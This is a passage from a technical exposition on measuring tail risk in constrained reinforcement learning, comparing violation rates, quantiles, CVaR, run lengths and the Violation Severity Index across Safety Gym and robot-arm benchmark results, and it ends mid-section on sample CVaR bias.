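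The HalfCheetah policy must also exceed the budget on mean cost, because those 85 episodes alone add more than 106 to the mean. The six episodes on PointButton1 could add as little as just over 7.5, so a policy could have that many severe violations and still have a mean within budget. Because there is only one policy per task, the counts describe these two policies rather than SAC-Lagrangian in general.

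## Cost quantiles and CVaR

A cost quantile is the reverse of a violation rate: the researcher picks a share of episodes, such as 95%, and finds the cost that this share does not exceed. For a share u between 0 and 1,

q(u) = the smallest x for which P(C ≤ x) ≥ u.

In finance, the cost quantile is called value at risk (VaR). When the costs of 100 evaluation episodes are sorted from lowest to highest, the 95th cost is the estimate of the 95% quantile. For the earlier policy, with sixty episodes at 0, thirty at 10, eight at 50 and two at 400, the 95% quantile is 50 and the 99% quantile is 400.

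Limiting a quantile is the same as imposing a chance constraint, since the 95% quantile is at most 25 exactly when no more than 5% of episodes cost more than 25. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) use "VaR" as another name for the chance constraint. A quantile therefore has the same weakness as a violation rate, in that it doesn't change when the costs above it grow. If the two worst episodes above had cost 1,000 each instead of 400, the 95% quantile would still be 50.

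### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk averages the quantiles over the whole tail:

CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

CVaR_0.1 is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. At α = 1, CVaR_α includes every episode and equals the mean cost. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR_α approaches the highest cost the policy can incur.

Papers on training methods often write CVaR as a conditional average, E[C | C ≥ q(1 − α)]. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) uses this form, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) equates it with the integral. The two agree when costs vary continuously, but episode costs in these benchmarks are usually whole numbers, and many are zero. If a policy costs 200 in 10 of 100 episodes and nothing in the rest, its 90% quantile is 0. Every episode costs at least 0, so the conditional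 average covers all 100 episodes and gives 20, the ordinary mean. The integral gives 200. Tetteh and Fleming chose the integral because it handles such ties correctly.

Rockafellar and Uryasev, whose paper of 2000 is the usual reference for CVaR, showed that it is also the solution of a minimisation problem:

CVaR_α = min over k of { k + E[max(0, C − k)] / α }.

Raising k by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by the same amount times P(C > k)/α. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of episodes cost more than k, and rises once fewer do. It is lowest at k = q(1 − α), where it equals the quantile plus the tail's average excess over the quantile, which is the average of the tail. A training method can use this form to adjust k and the policy together, without finding the quantile first.

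Every other choice of k gives a value at least as high, so setting k to the budget gives an upper limit:

CVaR_α ≤ d + (excess cost)/α,

where the excess cost is again the average of max(0, C − d). For Tetteh and Fleming's one-hazard policy, with its excess cost of about 1.6, the limit is 25 + 16 = 41. This matches the measured 40.9, because exactly a tenth of the episodes exceeded the budget. Some authors use the name for the excess cost itself. Jiang and colleagues call a limit on E[max(0, C − d)] a CVaR constraint, and by their usage the same policy would score 1.6.

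To estimate CVaR_α from N episodes, researchers average the αN largest costs. Tetteh and Fleming, for example, average the ten largest of 100. If αN is not a whole number, the integral definition of CVaR gives a partial weight to the episode with the smallest cost in the tail. With 30 episodes and α = 0.05, the tail consists of 1.5 episodes, so if the two largest costs are 300 and 60, the estimate is (300 + 0.5 × 60)/1.5 = 220. Keswani and colleagues round up to a whole number of episodes when they use recent training episodes, which would give 180 in this example. Both estimates tend to fall below the true value when there are few episodes.

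CVaR has another advantage over a quantile when an environment adds several kinds of cost. The CVaR of the total can never exceed the sum of the separate CVaRs, which is one of the properties that make CVaR what Yang and colleagues call a coherent risk measure. The quantile of the total can exceed the sum of the separate quantiles. Suppose hazards cost a robot 100 in 4% of episodes, and gremlins independently do the same. Each kind of cost has a 95% quantile of 0, but 7.8% of episodes include at least one of the two costs, so the 95% quantile of the total is 100. CVaR_0.05 is 80 for each kind and 103 for the total, which is below the sum of 160.

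### Four policies with the same mean

The policies in this table each ran for 100 episodes and have a mean cost of 20, within a budget of 25.

| Policy | Episode costs | Rate above 25 | 95% quantile | CVaR_0.5 | CVaR_0.1 | CVaR_0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 every time | 0% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 in fifty, 0 in fifty | 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 200 in ten, 0 in ninety | 10% | 200 | 40 | 200 | 200 |
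| D | 1,000 in two, 0 in ninety-eight | 2% | 0 | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |

D ranks safest of the four by the 95% quantile, with a value of 0. Its two disastrous episodes lie beyond the quantile because they make up only 2% of the total. B ranks last by violation rate, although none of its episodes has a cost above 40.

C and D both have a CVaR_0.1 of 200, because the worst ten episodes of each have a total cost of 2,000 units and CVaR_0.1 does not depend on how that total is distributed among the ten. Their CVaR_0.01 values differ by a factor of five. CVaR_0.5, the average of the worse half, is 40 for B, C and D. The choice of α therefore determines which differences a comparison can detect, and a CVaR is incomplete without its α, just as a violation rate is incomplete without its threshold.

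A smaller α is not always better, because it averages over fewer episodes. With 100 episodes, CVaR_0.01 is the cost of the worst one, so one unlucky layout can determine it.

### Two notations

So far, α has been the fraction of episodes in the tail. Other authors instead give the confidence level, which is the fraction outside the tail, so their CVaR at 0.95 is CVaR_0.05 here. Mistaking their 0.95 for the tail size would change policy D's CVaR from 400, the mean cost of its worst 5% of episodes, to 21, the mean cost of its worst 95%.

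*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses both conventions. It defines CVaR_α as the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, but then gives a weighting formula that averages the worst 1 − α. If α is 0.1, the definition covers a tenth of the outcomes and the weighting formula covers nine tenths.

Keswani and colleagues call their parameter ε a confidence level but define it as the size of the tail. In one of their theorems, they use ε as a confidence level instead, so the tail has size 1 − ε. The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of exceeding the budget when CVaR is within the budget. For a tail that decays exponentially, the printed bound is (1 − ε)/e, where e is about 2.718, but under the paper's earlier definition of ε the correct bound is ε/e. With ε = 0.1, the printed bound is 33% and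 the correct bound is 3.7%. Their main experiments use ε = 0.5, where the two formulas give the same value.

Readers can usually tell which convention a paper uses by checking what happens when the parameter equals 1. Yang and colleagues state that α = 1 is the risk-neutral case, so their α is the size of the tail, and WCSAC with α = 0.9 would be almost risk-neutral.

### The ratio of tail to mean

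When costs are never negative, the mean limits how large CVaR can be. Multiply the definition of CVaR_α by α:

α × CVaR_α = ∫ q(u) du from 1 − α to 1 ≤ ∫ q(u) du from 0 to 1 = E[C].

The inequality holds because the second integral also includes the cheaper episodes, which cannot contribute less than zero. Hence

CVaR_α ≤ E[C]/α.

Keswani and colleagues state the same limit and note that a policy reaches it when all its cost falls in the worst fraction α of episodes. C and D reach it at α = 0.1. CVaR also can't be lower than the mean, so the ratio of CVaR_0.1 to the mean lies between 1 and 10. Dividing that ratio by 10 gives the share of the total cost that falls in the worst tenth of episodes.

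Tetteh and Fleming publish this ratio for two algorithms on eight tasks. The table adds the share of cost. Each entry is the average of three training runs, except for OQ-SAC on Walker2d, which has five.

| Task | OQ-SAC mean | CVaR_0.1 | Ratio | Share in worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian mean | CVaR_0.1 | Ratio | Share in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0 | 0 | – | – | 308 | 597 | 1.9 | 19% |
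| Hopper | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 100% | 70 | 97 | 1.4 | 14% |
| Ant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 10% | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 21% |
| Walker2d | 2.4 | 10.7 | 4.5 | 45% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 43% |
| PointGoal2 | 58 | 358 | 6.2 | 62% | 55 | 475 | 8.6 | 86% |
| PointButton1 | 99 | 397 | 4.0 | 40% | 45 | 245 | 5.4 | 54% |
| CarButton1 | 88 | 468 | 5.3 | 53% | 49 | 331 | 6.8 | 68% |
| PointPush1 | 20 | 204 | 10.2 | 102% | 8 | 76 | 9.5 | 95% |

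A ratio of 10.2 is impossible, because the worst tenth of episodes cannot account for 102% of the cost. Averaging over training runs does not change this limit, so the discrepancy must come from rounding. A CVaR_0.1 that rounds to 204 requires a mean of at least 20.35, and a mean that rounds to 20 must be below 20.5, so the true ratio is between 9.9 and 10. Almost all of the OQ-SAC policies' cost on PointPush1 therefore falls in the worst tenth of episodes, and the rest average less than 0.2 each. The policies resemble C or D, and their mean of 20 is within the budget.

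The ratio of CVaR_0.1 to mean cost measures how concentrated the cost is in the worst episodes, but indicates little about how high it is. OQ-SAC on Hopper has a ratio of 10.0 with a CVaR_0.1 of only 1.0, and the ratio is uncertain because the mean of 0.1 could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15 before rounding. SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah has a ratio of 1.9 with a CVaR_0.1 of 597, because high costs are also common outside the worst tenth of episodes.

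On all four navigation tasks, both algorithms incur at least 40% of their cost in the worst tenth of episodes. Each entry is based on three training runs, so the exact shares could easily change if the experiment were repeated, but the ratios are far enough above 1 to show that these policies' costs are very uneven.

### Predicted tails and measured tails

Several training methods already penalise CVaR, but the CVaR they use during training differs from the CVaR of finished episodes. In WCSAC, a neural network called the safety critic predicts the mean Q and variance V of the future cost after taking a particular action in a particular state. The method treats this cost as following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which gives

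CVaR_α = Q + √V × φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For α = 0.1, this is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations.

The predicted cost is discounted. Keswani and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, as do Tetteh and Fleming, so a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value. A robot that is unsafe at all 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of about 100, and one that spreads the budgeted 25 units evenly has about 2.5. A limit of 25 is therefore much looser when applied to the critic's prediction than to the total cost of the finished episode. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference, describing their training limit as an approximate conversion of the real one.

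The prediction also applies to one state and action at a time. Suppose one layout in ten forces the robot to incur a cost of 200, the others have zero cost, and the critic can distinguish the layouts from the first observation. Ignoring discounting, it correctly predicts a CVaR of 200 for the bad layout and 0 for the others. Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe only if the prediction stays within the limit at every step, which it does not here. However, their rule for adjusting the safety weight uses the average prediction over stored states. Over the initial states of episodes, that average is 20, below a limit of 25, so the penalty would shrink even though the CVaR_0.1 of finished episodes is 200.

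A further difference comes from the Gaussian shape. The table applies the formula to the episode costs of the four policies.

| Policy | Standard deviation | CVaR_0.1 | Gaussian CVaR_0.1 | CVaR_0.01 | Gaussian CVaR_0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 55 | 40 | 73 |
| C | 60 | 200 | 125 | 200 | 180 |
| D | 140 | 200 | 266 | 1,000 | 393 |

The formula overestimates the tail cost for B, giving a value higher than any cost B incurs. For D at α = 0.01, it gives less than half the true value.

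WCSAC took the Gaussian approximation from Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov's *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which defends it on practical grounds. Training needs a CVaR for every stored step at every update, and the Gaussian provides one in a single formula. The paper acknowledges that a Gaussian has one peak and a thin tail, but argues that the collision penalty bounds losses in its environment and that the approximation covers only one state and action at a time. The second argument is stronger, because much of the variation between episodes may disappear once the robot can see the layout. The first argument is weaker in Safety Gym, where the bound on an episode's cost is 1,000 and the budget is 25. Yang, Simão and colleagues warn in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the Gaussian version may underestimate the cost, and find that a critic that learns the quantiles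 directly leads to more conservative behaviour.

A critic that learns only a few quantiles can miss rare costs. The critics in Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC predict 16 quantiles, the highest at 96.9%. For a cost distribution like D's, a critic that fitted all 16 perfectly would predict a cost of zero.

Keswani and colleagues try to reduce the dependence on the critic. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, penalises the critic's predicted CVaR when it updates the policy, but adjusts the size of the penalty according to the CVaR of recently completed training episodes. It calculates the latter from undiscounted episode costs, so errors in the critic do not affect the adjustment. For episodes like C's, whose mean cost is 5 below the budget but whose CVaR_0.5 is 15 above it, SL-SAC would increase the penalty, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian method would relax it. The recent episodes still come from a changing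 policy that is exploring, and the CVaR estimate depends on how many of them are used. Tetteh and Fleming tested a similar rule that takes CVaR_0.1 over the last ten episodes, which is the highest cost among them. For a policy like D, 82% of such sets of ten would contain no costly episode.

SL-SAC trains on the tail of the cost distribution, but Keswani and colleagues report mean costs as their main results, from five training runs with 30 evaluation episodes each. SL-SAC has the lowest mean cost on seven of ten tasks, counting a tie at zero. Keswani and colleagues also varied ε and found that training on smaller tails led to lower mean cost, but they again measured only the mean.

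CVaR_α cannot exceed mean/α, so SL-SAC's mean costs of 0.00 on HalfCheetah, 0.00 on Humanoid and 2.40 on Swimmer guarantee that its CVaR_0.1, averaged over the runs, is at most 24 on each. On the other seven tasks, the means are too high to guarantee that the tail is within 25. On PointGoal1, for example, a mean of 16.93 allows a CVaR_0.1 of up to 169. The ± figures don't help because it is unclear what they measure. Keswani and colleagues describe them as standard errors across runs, but the figure for Swimmer is 2.40 ± 7.00, and the standard error of non-negative numbers cannot exceed their mean.

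Some authors report tail statistics. Tetteh and Fleming say that McCarthy and colleagues measured CVaR_0.5 and CVaR_0.25 after training, on versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with 400-step episodes and a budget of 10.

Training a policy on its predicted tail cost may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a low measured tail cost. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced OQ-SAC's CVaR penalty with a penalty on mean cost, all three policies on HalfCheetah and all three on Hopper still had a CVaR_0.1 within the budget. Their WCSAC policies, trained with α = 0.1, had an average CVaR_0.1 far above the budget on Hopper.

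### Choosing a budget for the tail

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR_0.1 is at most 25, the limit that other studies apply to the mean. WCSAC, SL-SAC and the method of McCarthy and colleagues also replace the mean with CVaR and leave the limit unchanged. Keeping the same limit is convenient because there is no new number to justify, and any policy that passes the tail test also passes the mean test.

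Limiting CVaR_0.1 to 25 is much stricter than limiting mean cost to 25. Ray and colleagues set 25 as an average allowance, and some episodes will exceed an average even if nothing goes badly wrong. Suppose a policy is unsafe at each of 1,000 steps with probability 0.025, independently of the other steps. Its mean cost is 25 and its episodes differ only by chance, yet its CVaR_0.1 is about 34. To bring CVaR_0.1 down to 25, the policy would have to reduce its mean cost to 17 or 18.

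What the test guarantees may still justify the strictness. In a tail-safe policy, fewer than a tenth of episodes exceed the budget, since otherwise the whole worst tenth would cost more than 25. It also limits extreme episodes. If a fraction p of episodes cost at least a, where a is above the budget, the worst tenth must average at least p × a/0.1, so

p ≤ 0.1 × 25/a.

Under a CVaR_0.1 limit of 25, at most one episode in 400 can cost 1,000, compared with one in 40 under a mean budget of 25. A mean budget of 2.5 would give the same protection against extreme episodes, but it would also force ordinary episodes to cost almost nothing, whereas the CVaR limit lets them cost up to 25 each. A policy can meet the CVaR limit and still exceed 25 in some episodes. For example, if one episode in 100 costs 250 and the rest cost zero, CVaR_0.1 is exactly 25.

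As an alternative, Tetteh and Fleming lowered the mean budget during training to 10 or 5. With one training run per setting, SAC-Lagrangian produced tail-safe policies on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and PPO-Lagrangian did so on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah. A mean cost of 10 or 5 guarantees only that CVaR_0.1 is at most 100 or 50, respectively, so the tail-safe policies did better than the guarantee.

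A designer could also set a separate limit on the tail, as Jiang and colleagues do for the excess cost. If the mean must stay within 25, a limit on CVaR_0.1 is useful only between 25 and 250. A limit below 25 makes the mean budget redundant, and every policy that meets the mean budget also meets a limit of 250 or more. The choice within that range depends on how much damage a single episode may do.

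Tetteh and Fleming's main negative result does not depend on the exact tail budget. The lowest average CVaR_0.1 they report for any algorithm on a standard navigation task is 76, for SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1, so all of these averages would still fail with a budget of 75. The budget can matter in locomotion, where one of the five OQ-SAC policies on Walker2d has a CVaR_0.1 of 28.3, which fails with a budget of 25 but would pass with 30.

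## Severity that the episode total does not record

Violation rates, quantiles and CVaR are all calculated from the episode cost C, so they can't recover information that C leaves out. In a task where each unsafe step adds 1, a cost of 200 means the robot was unsafe for 200 steps, whether in one long stretch or many short ones. C doesn't record how severe the violation was at any of those steps.

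Suppose a robot works in a room with people. In ten of 100 episodes, it parks for 200 steps in a marked zone while nobody is near, which costs 200. In another episode, it hits a person at full speed and bounces off, so the fatal collision lasts one step and costs 1. The remaining 89 episodes cost nothing. CVaR_0.1 is 200, entirely from the harmless parking. A training method that eliminated the parking would reduce CVaR_0.1 to 0.1 and leave fatal collisions as frequent as before. Even a policy that killed someone this way in every episode, with no other costs, would have a CVaR_0.1 of only 1, within a budget of 25.

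A violation rate with a threshold of zero would count the fatal episode the same as each of the ten parking episodes. Measures of excess, such as Zhang and colleagues' violation magnitude, miss the fatal episode because its total cost is far below the budget.

### Runs of unsafe steps

One remedy keeps the 0/1 costs but looks at their order. Let L be the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode:

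L = the largest m for which c_t, c_(t+1), …, c_(t+m−1) are all above zero for some t.

E[L] is the expected length of the longest run of consecutive cost steps in an episode. Two episodes of 1,000 steps can have the same total cost, C = 20, but different values of L. The robot might be unsafe from step 301 to step 320, which gives L = 20, or at every fiftieth step, which gives L = 1. If the cost represents something that builds up and then recedes, such as heat in a motor, the unbroken run is more dangerous.

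L is a crude measure of duration. One safe step in the middle of a long run cuts it roughly in half, and an episode with ten runs of 20 steps has the same L as an episode with one. E[L] is also a mean over episodes, so it can hide a few very long runs, as mean cost can hide a few very high totals. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the CVaR of L instead.

A more serious limitation is that L can never exceed C when every unsafe step costs at least 1. A policy with low costs in all its episodes therefore also has short runs, so L cannot reveal a danger in it. The fatal collision, for example, has L = 1, the lowest value possible for an unsafe episode.

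### Violation-depth profiles

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, plot how cost accumulates within episodes. Write G_t for the cost accumulated up to and including step t. The violation-depth profile is

Ω(b) = E[ Σ γ^t × 1{G_t ≥ b} ],

where the sum runs over all steps, γ is the discount factor, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ω(b) is the discounted number of steps that a policy spends with at least b units of cost behind it. "Depth" here means accumulated cost, not the force of any single violation.

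The profile Ω(b) resembles a violation rate calculated at every threshold b. If an episode stops at step t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, then (1 − γ)Ω(b) is the probability that it has accumulated a cost of at least b by the time it stops. The area under the profile, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the expected discounted cost.

Unlike C, the profile depends on when the cost arises. With γ = 0.99, a run of 20 unsafe steps that begins at step 100 gives Ω(1) = 36.6 and Ω(20) = 30.2, an almost flat profile. If the robot is instead unsafe once every 40 steps from step 100 onwards, Ω(1) is still 36.6 but Ω(20) is 0.02. Discounting also means that late events barely affect the profile, because the second half of a 1,000-step episode carries less than 1% of the weight. A run of 20 unsafe steps that begins at step 860 has an Ω(1) of 0.02.

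Milosevic and colleagues computed profiles for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks from policies trained with soft actor-critic and no cost limit. They fitted an exponential curve, A × exp(−b/τ), to each profile. A is the height of the curve at b = 0, out of a possible 100, and τ is the scale on which it falls. The last column of the table gives the discounted cost implied by the fitted curve, A × τ/100.

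| Task | A | τ | Measured discounted cost | Cost implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 80.8 | 96.5 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Ant | 76.9 | 51.6 | 38.4 | 39.7 |
| Hopper | 62.5 | 72.4 | 36.7 | 45.3 |
| CarButton | 20.8 | 37.7 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| PointPush | 2.8 | 89.9 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| PointGoal | 3.8 | 39.7 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| RacecarCircle | 0.5 | 94.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

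On HalfCheetah and Ant, the robot soon exceeds the speed limit in most episodes, and the cost keeps rising. On PointGoal, by contrast, only 13% of episodes had any cost, so the mean of 4.2 corresponds to an average of about 32 discounted units per costly episode. Even a robot that was unsafe from the first step would need 39 unsafe steps to accumulate that much. Violations on PointGoal were therefore rare but long, which the mean does not show. The fitted curve also accounts for only about a third of PointGoal's discounted cost, so A and τ cannot replace the full profile there.

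Milosevic and colleagues designed the profile to check their own training method, not to grade severity. The method gives an episode with accumulated cost G a survival probability of exp(−λG) and rewards the policy for surviving. With λ = 0.9, the final value in their Safety-Gymnasium experiments, the survival probability is 1.1% at a cost of 5 and practically zero at 500, so a hundredfold increase in cost hardly changes it. They prove that survival can stay fixed while discounted cost grows without limit. The exception is a profile with an exponential shape and a height of exactly 100, where survival determines the discounted cost. HalfCheetah and Ant come closest to this profile. The paper's table lists Hopper as a match, but its text describes Hopper as a mismatch.

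With 0/1 costs, a one-step fatal collision adds to the profile only at b = 1, however hard the impact. The profile can reflect severity only if the cost of each step does. Milosevic and colleagues used such graded costs in their experiments on simulated human walking, including the amount by which the force on a foot exceeds 1.3 times body weight. They compared two training methods on one of the models, with three runs each. Survival was almost the same, at 0.69 and 0.68, but the average violation per step was 0.082 with one method and 0.111 with the other.

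### The Violation Severity Index

Measuring how hard a robot hits something requires a physical quantity such as force. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) records several such quantities for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It runs existing policies on two existing suites, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchen tasks, then scores safety from the recorded movements and forces.

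Each quantity has a threshold, beyond which the episode is unsafe, and a severe anchor, beyond which the violation gets the maximum score. For a quantity that peaks at x, with threshold τ and anchor s, the depth of the violation is

d = min(1, max(0, x − τ)/(s − τ)).

The score of an episode, v, is the largest d among the limits that apply to the task, and the Violation Severity Index (VSI) is the average of v over all episodes, safe ones included. The main anchors are twice their thresholds:

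| Quantity | Threshold | Severe anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | 200 N | 400 N |
| Movement of an object that the robot should leave alone | 5 mm | 10 mm |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | 30° |
| Torque in a joint | 87 N·m | 174 N·m |

A violation rate counts peak forces of 201 N and 500 N the same, since both exceed the 200 N limit, but their depth scores are 0.005 and 1. Depth is capped at 1, so an impact of 5,000 N also scores 1. Contact between parts of the robot's own arm has no natural magnitude, and Fan and colleagues score it as 1 whenever it occurs.

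Their recordings also show that a count of unsafe steps can be misleading. They measured the longest run of steps beyond the limit in each violating episode, and the table gives the median. Each second contains 20 steps.

| Violation | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | 1 step | 4 steps |
| Object moved | 42 steps | 47 steps |
| Carried object tilted | 24 steps | 57 steps |

A 0/1 cost would therefore add at least 42 to the episode total for a typical displaced object on LIBERO, but only 1 for the longest burst of excessive force in a typical impact episode. Even the 42 is a poor measure of harm, because the arm may push the object only once while the cost keeps accumulating as long as the object stays where it landed. An early push therefore adds more than an identical late one. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above 200 N for at least two steps,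 the number of force violations on LIBERO fell by 64%.

Policies with nearly the same violation rate can have different VSIs. On LIBERO, OpenVLA-7B, π0 and π0.5 violate a limit in 22.6%, 22.5% and 22.4% of 800 episodes, but their VSIs are 0.174, 0.140 and 0.147. Dividing VSI by the violation rate gives the average severity of an unsafe episode, which is 0.77 for OpenVLA-7B, 0.62 for π0 and 0.66 for π0.5. The two suites also rank differently by frequency and severity. Episodes that complete the task but violate a limit are more common on RoboCasa-365 (25.1%, against 17.9% on LIBERO), but those that reach the maximum score are more common on LIBERO (7.1%, against 4.5%).

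Fan and colleagues also use π0's results on RoboCasa-365 to contrast frequency with severity. Of nine policies, π0 has the lowest share of episodes that are both successful and unsafe (12.3%) but the highest VSI (0.318). This comparison makes the two measures seem to disagree more than they do, because π0 completes the task in only 32.4% of episodes, which limits how many can be both successful and unsafe. Across all episodes, including failures, it violates a limit in 55.9%, the second-highest rate of the nine.

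VSI is a mean, so it has the same weakness as mean cost. A policy with v = 0.5 in a fifth of its episodes and another with v = 1 in a tenth both have a VSI of 0.1. The CVaR_0.1 of v is 0.5 for the first policy and 1 for the second. Tail statistics and severity scores therefore address separate problems, and a researcher can combine them.

### Is a severity scale arbitrary?

One objection to VSI is that its scale is a matter of choice. It equates a 10 mm push, a 400 N impact and a 30° tilt, and Fan and colleagues concede that their anchors do not mark equal harm. They take the factor of two for forces from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, where it relates brief contact to sustained contact. They apply it as a rule of thumb to contact with furniture and objects.

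These choices affect the results. OpenVLA-7B touches its own arm in about 7.1% of LIBERO episodes, compared with 1.9% for π0 and 0.1% for π0.5. If self-contact scored 0 instead of 1, OpenVLA-7B's VSI could fall from 0.174 to as low as 0.103 while π0.5's stayed at about 0.146, so OpenVLA-7B could look better than π0.5 instead of worse. Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare because different limits apply. For example, the tilt limit does not apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack, which requires tilting the bottle.

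A 0/1 cost has the same problem. It needs a threshold for what counts as unsafe, and it weighs different harms against each other by treating every unsafe step as equal. On PointButton1, a step inside a hazard circle incurs the same cost as a step in contact with a moving gremlin, though nobody has shown that the two are equally harmful. On the velocity tasks, a robot at twice the speed limit incurs the same cost per step as one just above it. Designers of 0/1 costs rarely justify treating all unsafe steps as equally severe.

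An engineer can at least check the numbers on a scale in physical units. The limit of 87 N·m is the manufacturer's rating for four joints of the Franka Panda arm. Fan and colleagues also apply it to the arm's weaker wrist joints, where it is too lenient.

They also tested how much the ranking of policies depends on the thresholds by rescoring the same episodes with different thresholds. They measured agreement with the original ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for an identical order and about 0 for an unrelated one. Over six moderate changes, it averaged 0.87 for VSI and 0.81 for the share of safe episodes. In a third of these comparisons, the change affected no policy's score, so the rankings could not differ. Without those comparisons, the averages are 0.80 and 0.71. VSI, the graded score, thus depends somewhat less on the threshold than the safe-or-unsafe verdict does, probably because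 a small change of threshold shifts a depth only slightly but can reverse a verdict.

The VSI values are much less stable than the policy rankings. The average VSI on RoboCasa-365 is 0.541 with a force limit of 100 N, 0.251 with 200 N, and 0.070 with 500 N. A VSI therefore means little on its own. A researcher who wants to avoid the exchange rate can publish the peak force of each episode in newtons and leave the weighting to the reader.

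### Events the simulator cannot produce

Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym with the example of robots that work near people and should never injure them, but the suite simulates neither people nor injuries. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation lists only one way for a Goal episode to end, the 1,000-step limit, so nothing the robot does ends it early. In the worst possible PointGoal1 episode, the robot spends every step inside hazard circles.

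In Tetteh and Fleming's experiment with sixteen hazards on PointGoal1, CVaR_0.1 was 397, so the robot spent on average about 40% of its worst episodes inside hazard circles. Whether that is catastrophic depends on what the circles represent. If they represent a chemical spill, 397 steps inside may be far worse than one, but if they represent a cliff edge, the first step is fatal and the other 396 are meaningless.

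In other tasks the robot can collide with objects, such as the vases and gremlins that Ji and colleagues include. MuJoCo already calculates contact forces, so researchers could record the peak force in each episode without changing the tasks, much as Fan and colleagues did for robot arms. The forces would be approximate. Fan and colleagues warn that MuJoCo resolves contact once per simulation step, which smooths out short, sharp impacts, and those are the impacts a severity measure most needs to capture.

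Recording more cannot capture events that the simulator does not model. Fan and colleagues' scenes contain no people, and their limits do not cover heat damage or real spills. If a robot's arm never breaks in simulation, the estimated frequency of broken arms is zero however many episodes are run, and CVaR at any level does not reflect the risk of breakage. A low tail cost in such a suite is evidence only about the failures that the designers included.

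Researchers can add a rare disaster by hand, as a study of the training method BCPPO does with an artificial rare-event cost. They then know the tail contains a severe event and can test whether an algorithm learns to avoid it. Because they chose the event's probability and cost themselves, the result shows how the algorithm responds to such an event, but not how often a real robot would encounter one.

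## Estimating a tail from few episodes and few training runs

Researchers who add a rare disaster to a simulation by hand know its frequency. They have to estimate the frequency of any other event from evaluation episodes of a handful of trained policies. *SGPC* (2026), a paper on a new training method, uses five training runs and evaluates each on 100 episodes, which is typical of current work. Few of those 500 episodes fall in the tail, and all 500 come from only five policies.

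### Violation rates

Suppose a policy exceeds some cost threshold in a fraction p of its episodes. If the episodes are independent, the probability that none of n episodes exceeds the threshold is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p after such a clean record is the rate at which the record would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Episodes, all below the threshold | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
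|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Researchers therefore need about 3,000 episodes, none exceeding the threshold, to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes exceed it, but Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 per policy.

When some episodes do exceed the threshold, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. It contains every p that lies within z = 1.96 standard errors of the observed share p̂, with the standard error calculated from p rather than p̂. Solving for p gives

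[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The more familiar interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly for rare events. For one violation in 100 episodes, it runs from −1% to 3%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. The table applies the Wilson interval to four of Tetteh and Fleming's counts.

| Policy and threshold | Count | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
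| PointGoal1 with two hazards, C > 25 | 6 of 100 | 6% | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| PointGoal1 with one hazard, C > 25 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| PointButton1, C > 250 | 6 of 200 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| HalfCheetah, C > 250 | 85 of 200 | 42.5% | 35.9% to 49.4% |

The standard error of a rare event's estimated rate is roughly the rate divided by the square root of the number of events in the sample, so the error is about 40% of the rate with six events and 10% with 100. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the number of attempts needed to test a four-legged robot, the Go2, with a failure rate of 0.036%. Testers would need about 2,800 attempts per failure and 280,000 to collect 100 failures.

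### Why sample CVaR tends to be too low

Suppose a policy has a cost of 1,000 in 1% of its episodes and zero in the rest. Its mean cost is 10 and its true CVaR_0.1 is 0.01 × 1,000/0.1 = 100, four times the usual budget. The table shows how often an evaluation would produce each estimate.

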